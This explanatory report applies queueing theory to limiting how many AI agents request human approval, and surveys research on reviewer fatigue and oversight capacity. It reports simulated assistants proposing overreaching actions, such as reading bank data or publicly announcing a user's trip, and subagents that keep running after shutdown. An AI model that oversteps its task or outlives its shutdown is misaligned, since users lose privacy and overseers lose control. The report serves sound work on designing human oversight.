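# Limiting how many AI agents act at once when human reviewers and privileged tools are scarce

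## Why agents that need human approval have to be limited in number

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools, takes in the result and repeats. Much of this work, such as reading files or running tests, needs no permission. Privileged tools, such as write access to a code repository or a password for a live system, are riskier because they can change or expose something important. Organisations often require an agent to send an approval request before using a privileged tool and wait for a person to answer.

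It takes only a keystroke to start another agent, but a person has to spend time answering its requests, and adding agents doesn't give reviewers more time. An organisation that runs many agents therefore has to decide how many may act at once and what happens to the rest. Operators of large computer systems faced much the same decision long before language models, and most of the useful ideas come from them and from queueing theory.

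### Fifty agents and six reviewers

Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each sends two approval requests an hour, for a total of 100. Six people review the requests, and each review takes three minutes, so one reviewer can answer 20 an hour and all six can answer 120. Utilisation, which is the arriving work divided by the reviewers' capacity, is 100/120, or 83%. Requests sometimes arrive in bunches and have to wait, but the reviewers catch up.

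If each agent then starts one copy of itself, 100 agents send 200 requests an hour. Each copy is a subagent, meaning an agent that another agent (its parent) has started. The reviewers can still answer only 120 requests an hour, so utilisation is 167% and the backlog grows by 80 requests every hour. After eight hours, 640 requests are waiting, and the last in line will wait another five hours and twenty minutes.

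*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of workflows in which people check AI output, defines utilisation in the same way and requires it to stay strictly below one. At one or above, waits grow without bound. Sixty agents would load the six reviewers to exactly 100%, and because requests come irregularly, reviewers would sometimes sit idle for a few minutes and never be able to make up the lost time. The limit is therefore below 60 agents. How far below depends on how long a wait the company can tolerate, since waits lengthen steeply before utilisation reaches 100%. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, uses a formula for these waits that depends on the number of reviewers on duty.

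### Counting agents, requests or owners

Admission control means deciding, before work starts, whether to accept, delay or refuse an agent or a request when capacity is short. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites as a precedent Borg, Google's system for allocating its computers, which keeps each submitted job pending until the job is admitted. Anyone who runs agents can likewise separate accepting a job from running it.

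The fifty-agent company could base the decision on either of two numbers. The first is a concurrency limit, which caps how many agents or tasks may be active at the same time. A limit of 50 would have blocked every copy and kept requests at 100 an hour. But it would not help if the agents became busier. If each of the 50 agents sent four requests an hour, they would produce the same 200 as before without exceeding the limit.

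A rate limit caps the number of requests in a period. A company-wide limit of 100 an hour protects reviewers whether the extra requests come from more copies of an agent or from busier agents. But all hundred agents keep running, each with one request an hour instead of two, and they still use computing time and hold tools while they wait. A limit of two requests an hour *per agent* would not help, because a hundred agents could still send 200 an hour.

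A third possibility is to count each agent's use of shared capacity against its owner, the person or organisation it acts for. If the 50 agents belong to five departments and each department may send 20 requests an hour, an agent that starts a copy of itself gets its department no extra requests. This works only if the system can trace every copy to its owner, since an agent that appears under a new name escapes the count. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend that every agent have a persistent identity and a named, accountable owner. They also recommend platform-wide ceilings on concurrent subagents and on the rate of calls to other software, mainly to contain subagents that keep running after somebody has shut down the parent.

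*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that have to review AI output, builds on the same idea and adds a price. Each submitter with a verified identity gets an allowance of submissions per period. Submissions beyond the allowance take a separate path where each carries a cost, which the institution can adjust until its reviewers can handle the submissions it admits. Checking identities also takes capacity, so a second queue forms at that check if too many submissions take the costly path.

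### How many are waiting, and for how long

Little's law, which John Little published in 1961, is L = λW, where L is the average number of requests waiting, λ is the arrival rate and W is the average wait. The company can use it to calculate the average wait from its log without timing any requests. If an average of three requests are waiting and 100 arrive each hour, the average wait is 3/100 of an hour, or 1.8 minutes.

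*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves the law by considering a queue over a period T that begins and ends with the queue empty. Suppose N requests arrive in that period, and A is the area under a graph of the number waiting against time. The average number waiting is then A/T, and the arrival rate is N/T. The average wait is A/N, because each request adds to the area exactly the time it spends in line. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average wait gives A/T, the average number waiting. The proof holds however unevenly requests arrive and in whatever order the reviewers take them.

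Little's law also applies to the requests under review. A hundred requests an hour at three minutes each means five are under review on average, so five of the six reviewers are busy, the same 83% as before. Adding the three in line gives eight requests in the system, each spending an average of 4.8 minutes there. Little stresses that the law is exact for measuring a queue after the fact and does not forecast one. An operator can still use it to convert a limit on the average wait into a limit on the average queue. At 100 requests an hour, a company that wants an average wait of no more than six minutes has to keep the average queue at ten or fewer.

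### More agents, the same number of approvals

The example's endless growth assumes that agents keep sending requests while earlier ones are still waiting. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call such a system open because new work arrives whether or not the old work is done. In a closed system, a fixed number of users each send a request, wait for the answer and spend some time on their own before sending the next. A hundred agents that each stop until they get an answer form a closed system, so their queue can never exceed a hundred requests.

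The extra agents still achieve nothing. Suppose each agent works for 30 minutes between an answer and its next request, and the reviewers, who are always busy, answer 120 requests an hour. By Little's law, the full cycle for 100 agents takes 100/120 of an hour, or 50 minutes. Each agent works for 30 of those minutes and spends the other 20 in review, nearly all of it waiting. At any moment, about 60 agents are working and 40 are held up. With 200 agents, the cycle takes 100 minutes, but the reviewers still answer 120 requests an hour, so about 60 agents are working and 140 are held up.

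Letting agents start copies of themselves also removes a closed system's one protection, which is that the number of agents is fixed. While a parent waits for an answer, it may start a subagent that sends its own request.

Factory managers call this principle the theory of constraints, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies it to software: generating code faster does not raise a team's output if review and approval stay the same. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani (2026) advises developers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people means a low single-digit number. That is one practitioner's estimate, and the right number depends heavily on the work. In the example, each agent needs six minutes of a reviewer's attention an hour, so one reviewer can handle just under ten agents. If each review took 20 minutes, one reviewer could handle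 only one agent.

When work arrives faster than people can review it, an organisation may review it less closely instead of letting the queue grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before they join the shared code, rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, but the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

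Quality did not visibly collapse, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, although He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects. They also studied only one company, where conditions were unusually favourable, with no cap on spending for AI tools. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume may push developers towards AI review, though the paper's correlations cannot establish cause. Together, the two studies make it plausible that, without a deliberate limit on what reaches reviewers, the way code is reviewed changes to cope with the volume.

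### What to do with an agent at the limit

When no capacity is left, a system can do six things with the next agent or request.

- Queue it. The obvious cost is time, and a queue with no maximum length turns overload into unlimited delay, as Jarmak points out. Waiting also ages a request, since the file that the agent was going to change may have changed in the meantime. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, therefore rechecks the evidence after the wait and forbids the system to treat an expired request as approved.
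- Refuse it. The work does not get done, but the owner learns this at once, and the system spends nothing on a job that it would have abandoned hours later. The danger is that refused agents try again immediately and add requests just when capacity is short. Jarmak recommends a ceiling on retries as a share of all traffic, and random delays between them so that the refused agents do not all come back together.
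- Pause it. A paused agent sends no requests and can resume later. Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer, and pausing low-priority agents is one of their remedies when the load exceeds it. The agent may still hold a lock on a repository, or a half-finished change that no other agent can easily pick up, so the relief for reviewers can come at the expense of a tool.
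- Drop low-priority work. This protects the important requests if somebody has ranked the work beforehand. Any effort already spent on the dropped work goes to waste, and owners who choose their own rank have a reason to call everything urgent.
- Narrow its permissions. An agent without write access can go on reading and drafting, and it stops asking for actions that it can no longer take. It also cannot finish. The drafts pile up until somebody applies them or throws them away. Reid and colleagues do recommend narrower permissions whenever one agent hands work to another, but for security and not to relieve reviewers.
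- Let a machine decide. The agents keep moving and the reviewers see fewer requests. The cost is the mistakes that a person would have caught, and a second model may well miss them too: Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keep irreversible or unfamiliar ones for people.

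Reordering the queue can get urgent requests answered sooner, but if demand persistently exceeds capacity, the backlog grows in any order. *ZeroGate* concludes that only admission control or more capacity will stop that growth. Here, more capacity means more reviewers. Twelve reviewers would bring the doubled load back to 83%, but the number of agents could double again long before the company had hired twelve more.

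### Reviewers and tools run short in different ways

A privileged tool is either free or taken. If only one agent at a time may hold the lock on a repository, the tenth agent in line eventually gets a lock that works as well as the first agent's. Jarmak argues that concurrency limits belong on whichever resource is short, because repository locks, outside services and reviewers' attention each reach capacity at a different point. A single cap on the whole fleet leaves some resources idle or overloads others. When Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of scheduled work, the choice of policy made a difference almost only in the one pool where work regularly exceeded capacity.

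Reviewers have no such fixed limit. They can always answer faster by looking less closely, and tired reviewers may do so without noticing. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is rational because time spent on one check delays every other task in line. As congestion rises, the reviewer checks only the riskier outputs and lets more of the others through. This result is derived mathematically, not observed in real reviewers, but it fits He and colleagues' finding that the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month.

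Utilisation can look normal even when reviewers are rushing. Suppose the six reviewers, faced with 200 requests an hour, cut each review from three minutes to ninety seconds. Their capacity rises to 240 requests an hour, and utilisation returns to 83%, the same as before the agents copied themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, alongside simpler measures such as the age of the queue and the time spent on each decision. It seems reasonable to run a tool close to full capacity if its users can tolerate the wait, but reviewers need slack, and their limit has to be based on how long a careful review takes.

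Any arrangement for limiting agents has to specify what is scarce, what the limit counts, and what happens to an agent that reaches it. The fifty-agent company could treat reviewers' minutes as the scarce resource, limit the number of requests per department, and place requests over the limit in a queue of ten, refusing any more when the queue is full.

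## Setting the limit from the number of reviewers: the SARC proposal

The fifty-agent company knows that its limit is below 60 agents. To find it, the company needs a formula that relates the number of reviewers to how long approval requests wait, and *SARC* provides one. This May 2026 preprint proposes software that checks each action an agent plans before the agent carries it out. The software allows the action, blocks it, or sends it to a human operator for approval. In the main example, an agent that places orders for a company needs approval for any order of €50,000 or more.

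### The waiting formula

The proposal treats the operators as an M/M/c queue, a standard model in queueing theory. The first M means that requests arrive at random: one is as likely to come in the next minute as in any other, however many have just come. The second M means that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. The c is the number of operators, who share one line and can each take any request. The average wait is

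W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here W is the average time a request waits before an operator picks it up. One operator can answer μ requests an hour, so c operators can answer cμ. If λ requests arrive each hour, the spare capacity is cμ − λ. P is the probability that every operator is busy when a new request arrives.

That probability comes from the Erlang-C formula, which the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges in 1917. If a = λ/μ is the average number of busy operators, then

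P = X ÷ (S + X)

X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)!

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. X is the relative weight of the situations where every operator is busy, and S is the relative weight of those where at least one is free.

With 50 agents, 100 requests arrive each hour and each reviewer can answer 20, so a is 5. S is then about 91, X is about 130, and P is 0.59. The spare capacity is 20 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.59/20 of an hour, or 1.8 minutes, which matches the figure the company calculated from its log using Little's law.

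*SARC* defines λ as the number of requests per agent but then uses it as the total for all agents. Anyone applying the formula has to multiply λ by the number of agents first. Otherwise, a company with 50 agents that each make 2 requests an hour would enter 2 instead of 100 and wrongly conclude that nobody ever waits.

### From the wait to the number of agents

The preprint does not solve for the number of agents, but the step is short. If N agents each send r requests an hour, the total is Nr, and utilisation is Nr ÷ cμ. Choosing a target for utilisation and rearranging gives

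N = target utilisation × c × μ ÷ r

With a target of 80%, six reviewers, 20 reviews an hour and two requests per agent, N is 0.8 × 6 × 20 ÷ 2, or 48. The waiting formula gives the following results for values of N near 48.

| Agents | Utilisation | Average wait | Requests that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80% | 1.3 minutes | 1% |
| 50 | 83% | 1.8 minutes | 2% |
| 55 | 92% | 4.7 minutes | 15% |
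| 58 | 97% | 14 minutes | 47% |
| 60 | 100% | no stable value | no stable value |

Going from 48 agents to 58, an increase of about a fifth, makes the average wait ten times as long. Staying below the point where waits rise steeply matters more than the exact target. A company that slightly underestimated its review time could pass that point without adding any agents. If reviews took three and a half minutes instead of three, the 50 agents would take up 97% of the reviewers' capacity.

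Besides limiting the number of agents, a company can reduce how often each one requests approval. *SARC* suggests telling agents the rules in advance, so that they plan around actions that need approval, and argues that halving the number of requests can help an overloaded queue more than adding operators would. In the example, one request an hour instead of two would allow 96 agents with the same six reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the request rate automatically. When reviewers reach capacity, the system accepts a higher rate of model error and sends them fewer doubtful cases. This keeps the queue stable but leads to more mistakes at the busiest times.

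### Larger teams can run closer to capacity

An 80% target does not suit teams of every size. One reviewer who serves eight agents is also busy 80% of the time, but requests wait 12 minutes on average, about nine times as long as with six reviewers and 48 agents. Waits are shorter with the larger team because a request waits only when all six reviewers are busy.

Planners of call centres and hospitals increase spare staff in proportion to the square root of the load, a rule that *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces to a 1981 paper by Halfin and Whitt. The company's 48 agents keep 4.8 of its six reviewers busy on average, leaving 1.2 spare. Four times as many agents would keep 19.2 reviewers busy but need only about twice the spare capacity, so 22 reviewers would be enough, rather than four times the current six, or 24.

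This advantage depends on every reviewer being able to answer every request. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), another model of AI systems that pass cases to people, makes the same assumption about its experts. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that often only certain reviewers are scarce, such as senior reviewers or the few specialists who handle difficult cases. Suppose only one of the six reviewers may approve the use of production passwords, and a sixth of all requests involve these passwords. With 48 agents, this specialist gets 16 requests an hour and can answer 20, so the requests wait 12 minutes on average even if the specialist does nothing else. The company would have to calculate N separately for the specialist. Reid and colleagues similarly want a separate maximum load for each level of risk.

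Erlang-C also leaves out the time that people on large teams spend talking to each other. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulates teams of developers and coding agents and limits the agents by hours instead of requests. Monitoring all supervised agents has to take less time than the developers have left after talking to each other. Each new developer gives every colleague one more person to talk to, so twice as many developers can supervise fewer than twice as many agents.

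### When nobody answers in time

*SARC* gives every kind of approval request a reversibility window, which it defines as the time within which the action can still be undone without growing costs. If no operator answers within the window, the request is refused (default-deny). The window is ten minutes for orders of €50,000 or more and four hours for orders from new suppliers. The definition is awkward because an agent waiting for permission has not yet done anything to undo. In these examples, the window works as a deadline for the decision.

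The case for default-deny is strong when the action is dangerous. If unanswered requests counted as approved, actions would go ahead without review when reviewers were busiest, and anyone who wanted a harmful action approved could flood the queue and wait. Under default-deny, a flood can still delay everyone's work, but it can't get an action approved. The rule is harder to defend when doing nothing is more dangerous, for example when an agent asks to disconnect a server that is leaking data.

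A missed deadline is also more disruptive than an ordinary refusal. In the preprint's algorithm, when an operator refuses a request, the agent plans a different action and continues, but a timeout ends the agent's whole run. If the owner then restarts the run, the agent may send the same request to the same overloaded reviewers.

*SARC* tells designers to compare the average wait with the window. But the deadline applies to each request, and many requests can miss it even when the average wait is within the window. At 55 agents, the average wait is 4.7 minutes, less than half of a ten-minute window, yet 15% of requests wait longer than ten minutes. In the M/M/c model, the share of requests that wait longer than a time t is P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t), if requests keep their place in line after the deadline. If the system removes expired requests, the others wait somewhat less.

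The review must also finish within the window. Counting review time raises the share of requests that miss a ten-minute deadline at 50 agents from 2% to about 11%. The share is higher in the preprint's own example, where two purchasing managers take six minutes per review on average. Under the exponential assumption, 19% of their reviews take more than ten minutes even if a manager starts at once. Either the window is too short for the work, or real review times vary less than the model assumes.

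When waits exceed the window, the preprint's remedies include adding operators, blocking that type of action outright, and making the trigger stricter so that agents ask earlier. Asking earlier might leave more time for an answer. But according to the preprint, a stricter trigger also sends more requests to the operators, so it could easily lengthen the waits in an overloaded queue.

The evidence for all this is thin. The preprint tests its software without real operators, in a simulation with 1,000 purchase orders, repeated 50 times. The software produced about 160 approval requests per thousand orders, which at six minutes each means 16 hours of operators' time. When checks came only afterwards, about 27 violations of the €50,000 rule were executed per thousand orders. The software reduced this to zero, but so did a simpler rule-checking system. More importantly for the queue, the two simulated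 operators were busy only 42% of the time, so the simulation does not test what happens under overload. The preprint's graph of waits near full capacity comes from the formula, not from the simulation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*SARC* presents default-deny as a way to put Article 14 of the EU's AI Act into practice. The article requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to decide not to use the system in a given situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 sets no deadline for a reviewer's answer, so the ten-minute window is the preprint's own illustration. *SARC* argues that oversight cannot be effective if nobody is free to answer. This reading seems sensible, though *SARC* acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about how to turn the article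 into concrete duties.

Article 14's requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review reports that it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, listed in Annex III of the Act, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

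Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Ordering supplies or writing code does not obviously fall under any of these. Article 14 is therefore probably useful to the fifty-agent company as a guide to what oversight should achieve, but not a legal reason to limit its agents.

### Bursts, shared problems and blocked agents

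The figure of 48 agents depends on requests arriving at random and at a steady rate. They may not arrive that way if people start their agents at the beginning of the working day. Suppose the 50 agents send 140 requests an hour from nine until eleven and about 87 an hour for the remaining six hours. The average over the day is still 100 an hour, but by eleven o'clock 40 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 20 minutes. The queue clears only after noon. A company with this pattern should use the peak rate in the formula. At 2.8 requests per agent an hour, N falls from 48 to 34.

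Agents can also run into the same problem at the same moment, for example when a shared password expires. If the 100 requests an hour arrive in random groups of five instead of one at a time, the average wait at 50 agents rises from 1.8 minutes to 7, although utilisation is still 83%. The company would have to cut the number of agents to about 35 to bring the wait back to 1.8 minutes.

In the extreme case, all 50 agents ask for approval at once. The six reviewers can answer about 20 requests in ten minutes. With a ten-minute window and default-deny, the other 30 or so would time out, and the preprint's algorithm would end those runs. Fewer runs would end if the reviewers noticed that the requests were the same and the software let them answer all of them together. The M/M/c model doesn't include this option, because in that model each request gets its own review.

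Reviewers can handle more agents if the agents stop work while they wait. Such agents form a closed system, in which a long queue slows new requests, whereas Erlang-C assumes an open system, in which it doesn't. Suppose again that each agent works for 30 minutes on average between an answer and its next request. With 60 agents, the number at which Erlang-C gives no stable value, the average wait is only about 1.4 minutes, because each agent spends some of its time in review and therefore sends about 1.7 requests an hour instead of two. The reviewers reach their limit at about 66 agents.

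This makes 48 look cautious, but a company should be careful about relying on the difference. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that compete for one person's attention and can continue with other parts of a task while they wait. Agents with more independent work may benefit from asking earlier, since the answer can arrive while they are busy elsewhere, but this increases demand on the person. In Herbold's simulation, a backlog of unanswered requests also makes agents fail more often and ask for more help, which lengthens the queue further. This effect is an assumption of the simulation, but it is plausible wherever agents build on each other's unfinished work.

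Waits also depend on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly three minutes, waits near full capacity would be roughly half as long as with exponential times, but they would be longer if a few reviews took hours. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, work that passes review with an undetected error may come back and use reviewers' time again. If one in ten of the company's reviews led to another, N would fall from 48 to 43.

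These corrections do not generally cancel out. A company could probably run more than 48 agents if they work separately and stop when blocked, but it would need to run fewer if they share passwords, tools and a starting time. It can find out which case it resembles by logging when requests arrive and which agents send them.

### Regal's limit on simultaneous calls

Regal, which sells AI phone agents, applies the same reasoning to calls that the AI hands over to people. *Concurrency*, a page of Regal's product documentation, describes an AI agent that calls people about insurance and transfers promising calls to licensed staff. The agent handles 50 five-minute calls at once and transfers 40% of them, and each transferred call takes a staff member 30 minutes. Regal calculates that this would require about 120 licensed staff, and advises a company with fewer to lower the number of simultaneous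 calls.

Fifty simultaneous five-minute calls make 600 calls an hour. The AI transfers 240 of them, and 240 half-hour conversations keep an average of 120 people busy. A company with exactly 120 staff would therefore run them at 100%, where Erlang-C gives no stable wait. By the square-root rule, it would need about 126 staff for a caller to have the same roughly even chance of waiting as a request from one of the 48 agents. Likewise, a company with 60 licensed staff would have to set the cap somewhat below 25 calls.

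Regal's limit caps simultaneous calls, not transfers, so it works only while calls stay the same length. If the AI finished each call in two and a half minutes, the same 50 lines would produce twice as many transfers and keep 240 people busy. Regal also offers a setting that adjusts the AI's outgoing calls to the staff on duty, for companies whose staffing changes during the day.

The cap also applies to each AI agent separately, not to the company as a whole. For customers who need more than 50 calls at once, the documentation suggests duplicating the agent and splitting the calls among the copies. If a company had capped its agent at 24 calls to protect 60 staff, making one duplicate would bring the combined limit back to 48.

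Unlike *SARC*, Regal sells a product that enforces the limit. Its page gives only a worked example, with no figures on whether customers who lowered the cap had shorter hold times or fewer lost calls.

### Flow-by-Flow's limit on reviewers' hours

*Flow-by-Flow*, the proposal for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, caps the time that reviewers spend. An institution might allow its examiners 100 hours of review a week in total. Unfinished work stays in the queue for the following week. The institution uses its own records to set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise.

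Capping reviewers' hours requires no assumption about random arrivals or exponential review times. If reviews take longer than expected, the reviewers complete fewer of them but do not work longer or faster. The backlog can still grow, though. Suppose the fifty-agent company caps its six reviewers at 192 hours a week, which is 80% of six 40-hour weeks. The agents send 4,000 requests a week, which need 200 hours of review, so 160 requests remain at the end of the first week and 320 at the end of the second. To stop this growth, the company would still have to limit how many requests enter the queue, and the same figures would again give a limit of 48 agents.

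The proposal limits entry by giving each submitter an allowance and sending extra or unusually large submissions through a more demanding route. In the version that the preprint works out, a person taking this route shows an identity document at an office, waits for two hours or more, shows the document again and receives a code that admits one submission. The wait grows with the size of the submission, so one that scores eight times the threshold requires 16 hours. A language model can write a thousand submissions at almost no cost, but an identified person would still have to wait separately for each one.

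If the office can handle 100 submissions a day and 150 arrive, the second queue, for identity checks, grows by 50 a day. The reviewers remain protected, but submitters may wait longer for an identity check than they then wait in the review queue.

Hiroki Naito, who wrote the preprint, uses this waiting scheme to show that a route can place a burden on extra submissions without judging their content or using reviewers' time. Naito does not recommend the scheme and hopes for a less burdensome one. Waiting would make little sense for approval requests that expire after ten minutes. The cap on hours and the allowance transfer more easily to a company with AI agents. The allowance could be the 20 requests per department in the opening example.

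Naito intends the design for institutions that anyone can send work to, and excludes organisations that control how much work they receive. This excludes a company that decides how many agents to start. But if its agents can start copies of themselves, the company loses some of that control and begins to resemble a patent office, which can't control how many applications people send it.

*Flow-by-Flow* tests the design in a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumed values. The full design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only hiring and training reviewers, and did better in 91% of the combinations. That advantage depends heavily on how soon submitters learn to get around the score that measures a submission's size. If they do so within about six years, the design does better in fewer than half of the combinations, and Naito thinks it could happen in one or two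 years. The limit on submissions per person is more robust, and a similar limit is already in use. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv began limiting each submitter to two submissions a month.

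## Approval prompts and tired reviewers: an experiment and a model

The limit of 48 agents is useful only if reviewers examine each request before answering it. Utilisation can't show whether they do, since it looks normal even when they rush.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its users by default before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Nearly all the commands may have been harmless, so these rates do not prove that people had stopped reading. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started a task, so they evidently do push back on some things, though they may have rejected plans over taste rather than safety.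 A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

Approval fatigue usually means that people face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

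Code review shows signs of the same drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it and commented less over time, though this may be because the code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the same data and found no decline in how specific the remaining comments were.

### An experiment with three permission systems

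Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving an agent permission. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software each supervised a simulated personal assistant through the same scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which served the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned task. One was to read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and another was to post publicly that the user was travelling.

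One group approved or refused every action as it came up. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had not approved on its own. The model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the group, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private data.

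| Permission system | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Yan registered the outcomes and the analysis before collecting the data. The people who wrote their own rules did worst on one of those outcomes, blocked overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the second (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The data did not support two registered predictions, that rules would save people time overall and that the rules would match people's earlier preferences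 better than the model did.

Assignment to the groups was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, to bring it closer to the others in size. Without the late recruits, the gaps were 25 and 19 points, so they do not explain the result.

The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them when the action came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

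Yan does not treat the difference in the last column of the table as evidence that writing rules made people more lenient. Everyone in the first two groups saw a prompt for all seven overreaching actions, but people in the third group saw one only where they had chosen "ask". Ten of the 35 chose "never" for private data, for example, so the system blocked those actions without asking them. They were probably the people most likely to refuse, and their refusals are missing from the 66.8%.

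This selection probably does not explain the whole gap. The third group faced 245 overreaching actions, and 46 never reached a prompt. Even if people would have refused all 46, they would have approved 133 of the 245, or 54%, which is still a higher rate than in the other two groups. But that rate is only eight points above the second group's, a difference that could be due to chance. The systems also differed in when people decided and how much each decision covered, so the experiment cannot single out a cause.

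A reviewer who approves an overreach may still have read the prompt. Between 84% and 100% of the people prompted in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% to 48% let it announce the trip in public. People who approved without reading would have approved both about equally often. Many of the approvals may have been deliberate, given because the action was useful even though nobody had asked for it. If so, an agent can widen its own task just by asking, even when its reviewer is paying attention.

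Eighteen prompts are also far too few to show much about whether fatigue makes people worse over a long session. The second group answered ten prompts instead of 18 and was no stricter.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) works out what would follow if reviewers did get worse. Turan starts with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge, and hand-labels 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as actions that should be blocked.

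Other reviewers might label them differently. To estimate by how much, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the share of reviewer pairs who agree, averaged over all the actions. E is the share that would agree by chance if reviewers assigned labels at random, using each label as often as the group did overall. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Turan's three reviewers reached 0.52, which counts as moderate. If the three labels were equally common, E would be a third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 68% of actions on average. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. These reviewers were simulated, and real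 people might agree more or less often.

A program that Turan calls the guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 for stopping a safe action, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. If the person never makes a mistake, sending nearly all of these 125 actions for review gives the lowest penalty.

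The result changes when the reviewer tires. In the model, the reviewer judges the first C requests perfectly. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Safety then rises and falls with the share of actions sent for review, for the following reasons.

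1. If the guard sends nothing, every dangerous action goes ahead. The first requests it sends are the riskiest, and a fresh reviewer catches all the dangerous ones among them.
2. Lowering the threshold adds actions with lower scores. Fewer of these are dangerous, so each extra request finds less.
3. Once there are more than C requests, each extra one also pushes those behind it further down the line, where the reviewer is more tired.
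4. At some point, the dangerous actions that the reviewer now misses outnumber the extra ones that the guard has sent. Beyond that point, more review makes the system less safe.

Suppose agents propose 200 actions a day, of which 20 are dangerous and arrive evenly through the day, and C is 25. The second column below gives an assumption about how well the guard ranks risk.

| Requests sent for review | Dangerous ones among them | Average chance of a catch | Dangerous actions caught |
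|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 12.0 |
| 45 | 16 | 91% | 14.5 |
| 65 | 18 | 75% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 19 | 56% | 10.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 38% | 7.6 |

When all 200 actions go to review, the person sees every dangerous one but catches about half as many as when only 45 are sent. In Turan's simulation with the 125 actions, reviewing everything also lets more dangerous actions through. With a C of 25, the best policy sends 64% of the actions for review and misses 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when everything is reviewed. With a C of 50, the best policy sends 72% and misses 22%, compared with 39%. These miss rates are high partly because two thirds of the actions on the list needed approval or blocking.

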